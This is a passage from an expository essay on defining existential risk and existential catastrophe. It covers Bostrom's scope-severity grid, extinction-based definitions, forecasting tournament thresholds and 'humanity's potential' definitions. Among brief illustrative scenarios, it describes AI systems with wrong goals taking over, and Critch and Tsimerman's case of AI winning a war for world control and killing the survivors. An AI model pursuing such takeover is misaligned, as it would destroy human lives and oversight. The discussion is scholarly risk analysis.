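# What counts as an existential risk, and whether hazards can be sorted into potentially existential and not

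## What existential risk means and what is in dispute

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out early, or survive but suffer a loss about as large and permanent. The standard examples are all-out nuclear war, engineered pandemics, the impact of a very large asteroid, and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals and that nobody can stop.

People worried about human extinction before the phrase "existential risk" existed. In the history that opens Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), SJ Beard and Emile Torres point out that scientists mostly denied that any species could die out until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Mary Shelley published *The Last Man*, a novel about the sole survivor of a worldwide plague, in 1826. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent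 scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The phrase seems to come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an online guide to the terms, credits him with it. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, applied it to any risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most of the disagreement begins with the part about potential, since the part about annihilation is fairly clear.

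### Hazard, catastrophe and risk

In everyday speech, "a risk" can mean an asteroid, a collision with it, or the chance of that collision. Disaster researchers use different words for these. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference guide, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption, and disaster risk as the likelihood of such losses over a given period. Whether a hazard becomes a disaster also depends on exposure (which people and things are in its way) and vulnerability (how easily they are harmed).

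An asteroid whose orbit crosses the Earth's is a hazard, even if it misses. If it hit and killed everyone, the death of everyone would be the catastrophe. The risk is the chance of that happening over a given period, such as the next century. Deflecting the asteroid would lower the risk without making the catastrophe any less bad. A large store of food might also lower the risk by making an impact less likely to kill everyone, though it would not affect the asteroid.

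The boundary between a hazard and a catastrophe is not always clear. A megatsunami, a very large wave caused by rock, ice or an asteroid suddenly displacing water, is a hazard that becomes a catastrophe only if people are within its reach. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) considers the Boxing Day tsunami. It seems natural to call that tsunami a catastrophe, and not just the cause of one, because the deaths are part of what people mean by its name. Greaves thinks this way of speaking does not work for existential catastrophes, because most of what makes them bad lies in the long period afterwards, outside any natural boundary of the event.

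Greaves uses "existential catastrophe" for a type of event and "existential risk" for the risk of such an event. Bostrom used the second term more loosely in 2002, applying it to a hazard when he called the first detonation of an atomic bomb an existential risk. For the chance, he used the phrase probability of an "existential disaster", and gave his subjective opinion that putting it below 25 percent would be misguided. If we keep hazard, catastrophe and risk separate, a nuclear arsenal is a potentially existential hazard, the end of humanity in a nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe, and 25 percent is an estimate of existential risk.

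### Bostrom's grid

Bostrom proposed measuring how serious a risk is along three dimensions. Scope is the number of people at risk, intensity is how badly the event would affect each of them, and probability is the best current estimate of how likely the event is. He then drew a grid using only scope and intensity, with an example in every cell but one.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
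| Personal | theft of a car | fatal car crash |
| Local | recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | X: existential risk |

The column heading "Terminal" covers more than death. In Bostrom's sense, a person who suffers permanent brain damage or gets a life sentence has met a terminal outcome, and so has a people that falls into permanent slavery. When the term is applied this broadly to humanity as a whole, an outcome with billions of survivors can belong in the cell marked X. The "Endurable" column also includes catastrophes. Bostrom placed a world war with conventional weapons there, along with a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He kept a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan out of the X cell for the same reason, though it might well be terminal for the cities under attack.

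Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, renamed "intensity" to "severity" and "terminal" to "crushing", and added two rows beyond the global one, for harm that reaches many later generations and for harm that reaches all or nearly all of them. X moved to the corner for crushing harm to all or nearly all later generations. Ageing may explain the change. It kills everyone, so the 2002 grid would seem to class it as an existential risk, yet humanity carries on. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, suspects that this puzzle led Bostrom to add generations to the grid. Torres also objects, looking mainly at a 2008 version, that the rows now mix space with time. For example, a survivable mutation that one person passes on to every descendant is personal and lasts indefinitely, so it fits no cell. Torres would give space and time an axis each. Whether or not that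 redesign is better, the objection shows that duration, and not only the number of people harmed, separates X from its neighbours.

The X cell contains very different outcomes, which Bostrom divided into four classes in 2002. A "bang" is the fairly sudden extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth. In a "crunch", people live on but never become "posthuman", his word for a society of beings with technologically enhanced minds, bodies and lifespans. In a "shriek", they become posthuman but achieve only a very narrow range of what was possible and desirable. A "whimper" is a posthuman civilisation that gradually and irreversibly loses nearly everything of value. Only a bang is extinction by definition. A world in which technology permanently stalls counts as a crunch, even if there is no disaster anyone would notice.

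The same hazard can also belong to several classes. Bostrom lists badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human, with mistaken goals) as a bang, because it might kill everyone, and as a shriek, because it might take over and pursue those goals in a world that survives. An all-out nuclear war is a bang if nobody survives and a crunch if the survivors never rebuild. So we can't tell from the hazard alone which catastrophe, if any, would follow.

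Global catastrophic risk is a wider and looser class that includes existential risk. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use the term for risks that could bring death and destruction on a global scale. They deliberately left the threshold vague, but ten thousand deaths, as in a major earthquake, would be too few and ten million would be enough. A risk can qualify whether or not humanity could recover. The term therefore covers events like the two world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918, although, as Bostrom observed in 2013, these scarcely show on a graph of world population. Extinction risk is narrower than either term. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, treats it as one part of existential risk, alongside collapse without recovery and some stranger dystopias.

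### Probability and expected value

Neither version of the grid has an axis for probability. Bostrom noted this both times, writing in 2002 that probability could be superimposed on the figure and in 2013 that it could be a third axis. Without it, two hazards in the X cell look alike even if one is a million times more likely than the other to end humanity. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) make the related complaint that the typology gives little guidance for distinguishing risks within the cell. They would break each risk down as disaster research does, as hazard times vulnerability times exposure.

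Bostrom's stated view in 2002 was that a disaster need hardly be likely at all to count as an existential risk. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Later knowledge showed that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk at the time because the people involved could not yet rule the disaster out. He was using probability in the subjective sense, meaning a reasonable degree of belief given the available evidence. In practice he was stricter. He left supervolcanoes, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts off his list of bangs because they seemed too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster, but he included asteroid impact, which he called a very small risk. He evidently applied some probability cut-off, but he did not say what it was.

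Probability and size of loss are usually combined by calculating expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there are two hazards, and we count only people alive today.

- Hazard A has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 1 million people: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths.
- Hazard B has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing all 8 billion: 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths.

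Only B could cause human extinction, but by this measure A is slightly worse. B becomes worse if the loss includes people who would otherwise have lived later. In his most cautious 2013 estimate, Bostrom assumed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people throughout, which comes to 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. A one-in-a-million chance of losing those is an expected loss of 10 billion lives, a million times the figure for A. Both calculations use the same probabilities, but the second also counts future lives, so someone who gives no weight to future people has no reason to accept its result.

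The moral philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes at length, gave the best-known argument for counting future generations. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the larger difference between the first two. Parfit held that the difference between the last two is very much larger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the survivors' descendants might have a billion years ahead of them.

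### What people disagree about

The literature contains two disputes. The first is about outcomes, namely which events are existential catastrophes. Greaves reports that there is neither complete clarity nor uniform terminology on this, and sorts the candidate definitions by whether they appeal to extinction, the value that an event in fact destroys, the expected value that it destroys, or the loss of humanity's potential. These definitions classify some cases differently. In one, a nuclear war leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. In another, a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world, and most later people live badly under it. In a third, extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support at any one time. Humanity does not go extinct early in any of these cases, but analysts of existential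 risk worry about them all.

The other dispute is whether hazards should be sorted by their potential to cause an existential catastrophe. Bostrom thought in 2002 that these threats deserved their own category, partly because the usual way of managing danger, trial and error, doesn't work when the first error may leave no chance to correct it. Critics think the category distorts attention. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, an essay on the vocabulary of people who give great weight to the far future, argues that assumptions that began as rules of thumb have become part of the terms' meaning and lead people who use them away from calculating expected value. Liu and colleagues worry instead that a search for hazards that could destroy humanity in a single event may miss slower routes to the same outcome, through weak institutions or through several lesser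 disasters that interact.

Much of the argument is easier to follow once it is clear whether someone wants to classify outcomes or hazards. Classifying outcomes means deciding which possible futures contain an existential catastrophe. This is a matter of definition, and it doesn't establish what could cause the catastrophe or how likely it is. Someone classifying hazards might count asteroids of a certain size as potentially existential but exclude ordinary earthquakes. That requires both a definition of the outcome and facts about what the hazard can do.

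Or the line may divide what gets priority from what does not. Bostrom uses a line between outcomes in roughly this way in his rule of thumb, Maxipok: maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He offered it as an aid to setting priorities, not as an absolute principle, since there are other moral aims.

A person can accept one of these distinctions and reject the others. Someone may think that extinction differs in kind from every lesser disaster and still choose between an asteroid survey and a vaccine programme by multiplying probabilities by losses, without using a list of potentially existential hazards. Someone else may keep such a list only to divide up research, without giving the hazards on it any priority.

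## Defining existential catastrophe as human extinction

Greaves starts with the simplest definition, that an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species. Taken literally, this definition gives some plainly wrong answers, so Greaves revises it in steps.

One problem with this definition is that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains. If our descendants lasted until then, their extinction wouldn't be a catastrophe that could matter to any decision. Greaves therefore adds the word "premature" to the definition.

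Greaves doesn't say how early extinction must come to count as premature. *Extinction of the human species* notes that the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years, by which time people may have adapted or moved elsewhere. If they have done neither and die with the planet, their extinction would be premature relative to the life of the universe but very late relative to the usual life of a species. The vagueness matters little in practice, because extinction in the next century or two would be premature on any reading.

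The phrase "the human species" is also a problem. If *Homo sapiens* evolved so far that biologists classed our descendants as a new species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, even if nothing bad had happened to anyone. Greaves makes much the same point about replacement by genetically enhanced people, by artificial intelligence or by a rival species that had mutated. These need not be catastrophes from an impartial point of view, provided the successors have what Greaves thinks makes humans special. One such trait is an unusually high capacity for well-being, which goes with sentience. The other is the intelligence that has let humans multiply and raise their living standards, and may one day let them settle other planets. So "the human species" in the definition becomes "intelligent and sentient life".

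The last revision to the definition identifies the relevant life by its origin rather than its location. "Life on Earth" is too narrow, because the Earth becoming uninhabitable wouldn't be an existential catastrophe if people lived equally good lives on other planets. "Life anywhere" is too broad, because our own extinction wouldn't count if some unrelated alien civilisation survived. Greaves settles on "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

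Bostrom's 2002 definition mentions only intelligent life, so if machines with no experiences replaced humanity, Earth-originating intelligent life would arguably not have ended. Greaves's wording includes the word "sentient", so the same replacement would count as an ending. Greaves recognises in a footnote that even this wording can give the wrong answer. Greaves thinks it need not be an existential catastrophe if non-sentient AI replaces humanity and then creates large numbers of other beings with good lives, because intelligence and sentience are stand-ins for something more fundamental, that many beings live well throughout the long future.

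### The definition in law, forecasting and AI risk

People who use an extinction definition in practical work have mostly not adopted these repairs. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress defined existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This wording is now in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* (2022) title, which doesn't define human extinction or provide for successors. A July draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2022) used the shorter phrase "the risk of human extinction". The change may matter because a risk can be large or small, whereas "potential" can be read as mere possibility. On that reading, a very unlikely route to extinction would qualify just as a likely one would.

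Congress used the word "existential" more loosely elsewhere in the Act. The Act's definition of "global catastrophic and existential threats" requires only consequences severe enough to cause systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, or significant harm to human civilisation. An earlier Senate bill included human extinction in that definition, but the enacted text does not. The Act also orders the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, which it defines separately as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* reports that the department has since published its first assessment.

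Forecasters need a more precise definition so that someone can decide whether the event happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters" with strong records on short-range questions, estimated the chances of various disasters. According to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute, the question on AI asked for the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 or 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that this did not require literal extinction. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the user lbiii (2024) set the same threshold in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*.

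A headcount is easier to check than extinction, but it isn't quite the same thing. *Extinction of the human species* describes extinction as a catastrophe that kills virtually everyone, in every environment people live in, and leaves any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Under the tournament's threshold of 5,000 people, a fall to 4,000 healthy people living close together would count as extinction, even though they might repopulate the Earth. Humanity would die out if the only survivors were 50,000 infertile people, but that would not meet the threshold. Still, 5,000 is only about one person in 1.6 million of today's population, so the approximation is much closer than most alternatives. On another Metaculus question, forecasters gave a 22 percent chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million, a loss of about 95 percent.

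The tournament's organisers also had to say who counts as human. For questions on how long humanity would last and how many people would be born, Williams reports a purely biological test. Humans were creatures that met any one of these conditions:

- a chain of live births connects them to people alive in 2022;
- they could mate with people from 2022 and produce viable offspring;
- at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors from 2022 would identify them as *Homo*.

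Evolved descendants pass this test however strange they become, as Greaves would want, but conscious machines fail it even if their lives are rich. This difference could affect the forecasts, since participants disagreed about, among other things, whether technological change would produce post-human beings.

The tournament had no separate category for existential catastrophes short of extinction. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind it, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that they split "existential catastrophe" into extinction and the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years. Humanity might well recover from the second. That category would include a collapse that kills most people and never ends, but also disasters that people recover from in a generation. A permanent dictatorship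 that killed few people would fit neither category.

Critch and Tsimerman drew the boundary differently again. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to answer people who ask how AI could possibly lead to human extinction. Their term is "omnicide", an event in which all or almost all humans are killed. They sort such events by whether anyone intended to kill, and if so who:

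- Nobody. Robots come to dominate the economy and politics, solar panels and other machine infrastructure replace farmland, and most of the remaining people starve.
- States. Governments program their drone fleets to retaliate when an enemy crosses a fixed line, and one automatic response triggers another until the war is global.
- Institutions. A robotics company at war with governments releases lethal pathogens, having kept a vaccine for its own staff.
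- Individuals. A group that wants humanity gone rehearses the attack in a simulated world until the plan works.
- AI systems. They win a war for control of the world, keep the survivors comfortable for a time, and kill them once the economy can run without people.

Critch and Tsimerman say that every omnicide fits at least one category, and they avoid overlaps by assigning each one to the first category that fits. They count an omnicide as intentional even if the intent was to kill only some people, following the legal rule that someone who kills bystanders in the course of a murder has murdered them too. The stories are meant to show that each category has a possible member, and are not evidence of how likely any of them is.

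Omnicide is broader than extinction because "almost all" allows survivors, but narrower because somebody or something has to do the killing. Critch and Tsimerman left out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because they considered killing more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. The table applies the wordings to three cases. The US entries assume the ordinary meaning of "human extinction", and the tournament entries assume that the event happens before the question's deadline.

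| Case | Greaves's extinction definition | US Act | Tournament threshold | Omnicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-run war leaves 3,000 people, whose descendants repopulate the Earth | no | no | yes | yes |
| People stop having children, and the last person dies of old age | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Conscious, intelligent machines succeed humans, who die out peacefully | no | yes | yes | no |

### Advantages of drawing the line at extinction

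These differences are small, since all the wordings depend on whether anybody is left alive, a question of fact that two people could agree on even if they disagreed about everything in ethics. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, give a "simple definition" on which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the end of existence of our descendants. They like it because it is a natural division and easy to understand. They propose a different definition for unusual cases, but advise saying "extinction risks" whenever that term will do, because everyone knows what it means and "existential risk" is jargon.

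Because extinction is a definite event, people can put probabilities on it and compare them, though this doesn't make the probabilities accurate. If everyone dies, nobody is left to score the forecasts, and even a forecast that humanity will survive to 2100 can't be checked until then. For questions about years after 2030, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament instead rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well. This is little evidence of how well either group can forecast extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, acknowledge that even skilled forecasters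 are limited in how well they can predict rare or unprecedented events.

Extinction definitions are also what Greaves calls "purely descriptive", meaning that they use no evaluative concepts. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that this might have advantages, such as making existential risk easier to discuss in scientific settings that discourage openly evaluative language. Greaves isn't persuaded that this settles the matter, because scientists could study particular events in neutral terms whatever ethical reasoning had led them to choose those events.

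A descriptive definition also doesn't remove disagreement about values. People who agree on which events count may still disagree about how bad those events are, whereas if they define existential catastrophe by how bad it is, they may disagree about which events count. Greaves thinks neither approach is clearly better. For forecasting, though, the descriptive approach seems clearly better, because people can't usefully compare their probabilities unless they are forecasting the same event.

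### What an extinction definition leaves out

Cotton-Barratt and Ord show the main weakness of this simple definition with an example. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, leaving no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that nobody can farm for decades, and the last humans die. Under the simple definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the takeover did the worst damage, after which extinction was only a matter of time.

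A defender of the definition could perhaps count the takeover as a cause of the extinction if the regime had stopped people from storing food or settling elsewhere, but the example doesn't require this. A free civilisation might have died in the same eruption, and its people would still have had thousands of years of freedom first. *Extinction of the human species* reports that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could wipe out humanity, but the example works just as well with an asteroid. The definition creates a practical problem, because someone who cared only about extinction would have prepared for the eruption and had no reason to resist the regime.

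The definition also omits permanent collapse, which is a different kind of case because extinction may not come early at all. Suppose that 8 billion people would otherwise have been alive at any given time over the next million years, and that a nuclear war holds the number down to 8 million for the whole period. The war removes 99.9 percent of the years of human life, while extinction would have removed 100 percent, and the lives that remain after the war are also worse. It is hard to see why a definition meant to pick out the worst outcomes should include extinction but not this collapse. For this reason, Greaves considers extinction a useful concept but wants a broader one for events that massively reduce the size or welfare of the future population.

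Greaves has some sympathy with the objection that "existential" ought to concern existence, and that a collapse with survivors doesn't. But she points out that this is an objection to the word. If "existential" refers only to extinction, the broader category needs another name and still needs a definition.

### Whether extinction would be enormously bad

The objection so far has been that an extinction definition is too narrow. Some philosophers would add that extinction may not be among the worst things that could happen.

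The view that human extinction would be enormously bad follows most easily from totalism, which measures how good an outcome is by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. If future lives would be good on the whole, extinction would prevent an enormous amount of welfare. Person-affecting views focus on how outcomes affect particular people. On the stricter versions, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist are not there to be worse off. Killing everyone alive today would still be terrible on such a view, but it is much less clear that the absence of later generations would add to the loss. Greaves says only that the implications of person-affecting views are less clear than those of totalism, and notes that some philosophers conclude that extinction would be enormously bad without relying on welfare at all.

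Another source of doubt is the weight given to suffering. Someone who thinks preventing suffering is far more important than creating happiness may expect a long future to contain a great deal of suffering, and so not regard its loss as bad overall. A third source of doubt is the harm humans do to other animals. Greaves cites Todd May and David Benatar for the view that this harm is so great that our early extinction would be a net gain, even by the totalist's standard of adding up welfare.

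None of these arguments changes what counts as extinction. A person who thinks human extinction would be good can still use the tournament's threshold of 5,000 and estimate the same probability. But they will reject the word "catastrophe" and the assumption that a higher probability is worse news. This is another reason to follow Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to say "extinction risk" when referring to extinction.

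Greaves's repaired wording depends more on value judgments. "Intelligent" and "sentient" are descriptive words, but Greaves chose them because those properties seemed to matter morally. Someone who valued the human species for its own sake would see no need to replace it with a wider class.

The dispute also affects attempts to define existential catastrophe more broadly than extinction. A natural way to include permanent dictatorships and collapses is to count any event that is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, which Greaves explicitly assumes for simplicity. People who reject that assumption may still regard a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe, but they need another benchmark. For someone whose doubts come from the treatment of animals, Greaves suggests using the intrinsic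 value of the human lives that extinction would cut off and ignoring the effects on other species.

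## Defining it as the destruction of humanity's potential

Greaves reports that most writers on existential risk define an existential catastrophe by the loss of what humanity could have become, rather than by comparing other disasters with extinction. In 2013 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life too early or to cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" for developing in desirable ways. In *The precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction.

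In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example, a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and a supervolcano later kills everyone. Both definitions correctly count the takeover as the existential catastrophe, because that is when humanity loses its potential.

Ord leaves out extinction because it would already count as destroying humanity's potential. He uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like Bostrom's longer phrase. He also omits "permanent", though his discussion makes clear that he means permanent losses. Greaves therefore calls the two definitions essentially equivalent. That seems right about what Ord and Bostrom intended, except that Bostrom writes of *desirable* development, which his paper goes on to tie to advanced technology, while Ord's definition leaves open what the potential is for.

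### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom's 2013 paper sorts existential catastrophes by how far humanity gets towards "technological maturity", meaning roughly the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. His four classes correspond loosely to the bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers in his 2002 paper.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An engineered pandemic kills everyone |
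| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | The survivors of a nuclear war never rebuild industry |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity, but in an irredeemably flawed way | People replace themselves with machines that feel nothing |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them | A civilisation spread over many planets destroys itself in a war |

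Permanent stagnation includes collapse without recovery, a cycle of repeated collapses, and a plateau far below technological maturity. If a technologically mature civilisation dies out too soon, that is classed as subsequent ruination rather than human extinction.

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by whether they lock in a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. A civilisation that stays comfortable but stops advancing fits this list awkwardly, since the people living in it might not find it terrible. Michael Aird, who examined both definitions in a series of posts for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, quotes Ord as saying that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, merely locking in the present state would be an existential catastrophe. Ord compares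 this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time but may lose a great deal later.

Aird concludes that an existential catastrophe need not be a distinct event, or look like a catastrophe to anyone living through it. With climate change, Ord dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which might come long before the worst effects. Some of the dystopias he describes would even have popular support. People might permanently establish a single fundamentalist religion, or continue some serious form of harm indefinitely because they never recognise it. This follows from defining catastrophe by potential, since people can lose options without noticing. The definition also makes existential catastrophes harder to identify than extinctions, about which there would be little doubt.

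### What "potential" could mean

Ord chose not to specify how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. One simple proposal is that the potential is the set itself. Kritika Maheshwari points out in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, that these futures include genocides and ages of mass suffering, so extinction would be bad partly because it would deprive us of those. Maheshwari suggests counting only good futures, or speaking of humanity's "positive potential". Bostrom's word "desirable" already limits the potential to good futures. All of these wordings require a judgment about which futures are good.

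Maheshwari also questions Ord's comparison between humanity and a young person with most of life ahead. The philosopher James Lenman had argued that a species has no natural life story. Whether humanity is now in its childhood or its old age depends on how much longer it lasts. Maheshwari asks how anyone would establish that humanity had fulfilled its potential, or that it hasn't done so already. These are good questions, but the definition doesn't depend on the comparison. It requires only that much better futures are open to us than the ones a catastrophe would leave.

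In an endnote, Ord considers defining potential more exactly, as the value of the best future that remains possible. Potential could then fall but never rise, because a future that has become impossible doesn't become possible again. An existential catastrophe would be an event that greatly lowers this value.

Greaves's first objection is that perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. If everyone died, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom, so even extinction might not lower the best case. The second objection relies on a less remote possibility. In a case Greaves calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a totalitarian regime takes over the world. Its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 percent chance that people will overthrow it.

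Suppose, for illustration, that a flourishing future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth 0. Before the takeover, humanity had an even chance of a future worth 100 or one worth 0. If people overthrow the regime, humanity has those same chances again.

- The best future still possible was worth 100 before the takeover. It is worth 100 afterwards too, because the regime might fall and humanity might then flourish. By this measure humanity has lost nothing.
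- The chance of flourishing was 50 percent before the takeover. Afterwards it is 1 percent of 50 percent, or 0.5 percent. By this measure humanity has lost 99 percent of its prospects.

A definition of existential catastrophe should plainly include the takeover, but the best-case reading excludes it because it ignores how likely the best case is. A defender might reply that only realistic possibilities count. Greaves answers that whether a possibility is realistic depends on its probability, so the reply already gives up the best-case reading. A probability cut-off would also give strange results. If we ignored every escape route with a chance below 2 percent, a regime with a 1.9 percent chance of falling would have destroyed all of humanity's potential, and one with a 2.1 percent chance would have destroyed none of it.

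In the same endnote, Ord considers another reading, on which potential is the value we should expect if humanity follows the best course of action open to it. This is closer to how we talk about people. A gifted student who never studies still has potential, and so might a humanity that is likely to waste its opportunities. But Greaves thinks this reading excludes many of the scenarios that worry people, because they are catastrophes precisely because humanity fails to act well. If everyone acted as well as possible after the takeover, the dictator would resign, so on this reading the takeover destroys very little of humanity's potential.

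Much depends on who counts as "humanity". If machines that nobody can switch off enforce the regime, even perfect conduct by every human might offer only the 1 percent chance, and the reading gives the right answer. But it still fails if the regime lasts because enough people keep obeying it. Greaves concludes that "potential" makes most sense as a name for expected value, in which case a definition might as well mention expected value directly.

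### How permanent and how large the loss must be

Taken strictly, Bostrom's word "permanent" would exclude a dictatorship that humanity might escape, at least until we knew that it never would. Ord's definition is looser. In an explanation quoted by Aird, Ord says it covers cases where "some remote chance of recovery" remains, which presumably includes a 1 percent chance.

But the period that the chance covers matters. Greaves's 1 percent is the chance that the regime falls at any time before humanity dies out. A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling in *each century* would have about a 63 percent chance of falling within 10,000 years, a short time compared with the billion years for which Bostrom assumed the Earth would stay habitable. Such a regime would be terrible to live under, but it probably wouldn't cause a permanent loss of potential, provided that humanity could recover after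 it fell.

The requirement of permanence also excludes some short disasters, however bad they are. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who, during this century, creates an astronomical number of people whose lives are nothing but torture, more people than we would expect to live after 2200. Then the sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal. This could be as great a loss of value as extinction, but humanity's potential from 2200 onwards is intact. Greaves is content to exclude the case because it is unrealistic and the real worries all concern lasting losses. That is a reasonable way to focus research, but it means "existential catastrophe" no longer covers everything as bad as extinction, which someone who gives special weight to suffering may find hard to accept.

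How much potential must be lost is even less clear. Ord leaves the thresholds vague but says that the greater part of our potential must be gone, with very little remaining. Aird worries that readers will take "destruction" to mean complete destruction, and would prefer to speak of destroying "the vast majority" of humanity's potential. He calls a smaller permanent loss a "non-existential trajectory change", and adds that "non-existential" doesn't mean "not important".

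Suppose climate change permanently halves the number of people the Earth can support, and that the value of the future is proportional to how many people live in it. Losing half of humanity's potential is arguably "drastic", as Bostrom's definition requires, but it is well short of the vast majority, which is Aird's threshold. On Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, the loss would be 5 × 10¹⁵ lives, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Aird's threshold therefore excludes some enormous losses. How often this matters depends on how many possible futures involve intermediate losses. If nearly all of them keep either most of the potential or almost none, a vague threshold will rarely change which risks count as existential.

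*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that genocide fits Bostrom's definition as a permanent constraint on humanity's potential, because its perpetrators try to remove some ways of being human from the Earth for good. The loss is permanent, but Bostrom also requires it to be drastic for humanity as a whole, and in 2002 he classed genocide as a local terminal risk. Genocide doesn't qualify on Aird's reading either, since the survivors could still achieve most of what humanity might. These definitions count only losses to the species as a whole, so a people can lose its entire future without an existential catastrophe.

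### Whose potential counts

In a second post for Convergence Analysis, Aird quotes Ord's explanation that he focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, and so the only ones who can examine the world and try to do what is best. Ord doesn't mean that only humans matter, since the value of what they do depends partly on how it affects other animals and anyone else. His use of "humanity" also includes any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

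Who can act and who benefits are therefore separate questions. Separating them helps with the case that Greaves's extinction definition gets wrong, in which non-sentient AI replaces humanity and then creates many beings with good lives. If the AI is a moral agent that we brought into existence, humanity in Ord's sense has continued and is using its potential well. If the AI creates no beings that can feel anything, Ord can still count the replacement as a catastrophe, and he gives it as an example of a dystopia that people might choose by mistake.

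Moral agents with no connection to us are another matter. Aird lists three ways in which they might exist:

- another intelligent species evolves on Earth after humans die out;
- one evolves here after humans have left for other planets;
- intelligent life arises elsewhere in the universe.

Read literally, Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes the first two, but he wrote in 2009 that the fate of a substitute species wouldn't strictly be part of the future of humanity. Aird therefore prefers "humanity (or its 'descendants')".

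Aird also considers dropping humanity from the definition and referring to the potential for value in the universe. But then human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe if some other species would have done equally well in our place. He keeps humanity in the definition and accepts the odd implication that an existential catastrophe might in theory not be very bad, because others would make good use of our part of the universe. He doesn't think this possibility should much affect how strongly we value reducing existential risk.

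In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) would instead concentrate on *Homo sapiens*, because researchers can study the existing species empirically and ask its members what future they want, but cannot consult posthumans. This is a sensible way to choose a research subject, but using it to define what we have reason to protect brings back the problem of descendants who evolve into a new species.

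### Whether the definition carries techno-utopian values

Cremer and Kemp's main objection is that the standard definitions depend on a particular set of values, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It has three parts:

- transhumanism, which sees value in enhanced or posthuman ways of living;
- total utilitarianism, which combines totalism with a duty to maximise the total;
- strong longtermism, on which some of our choices ought to be the ones with the best expected effects on the far future.

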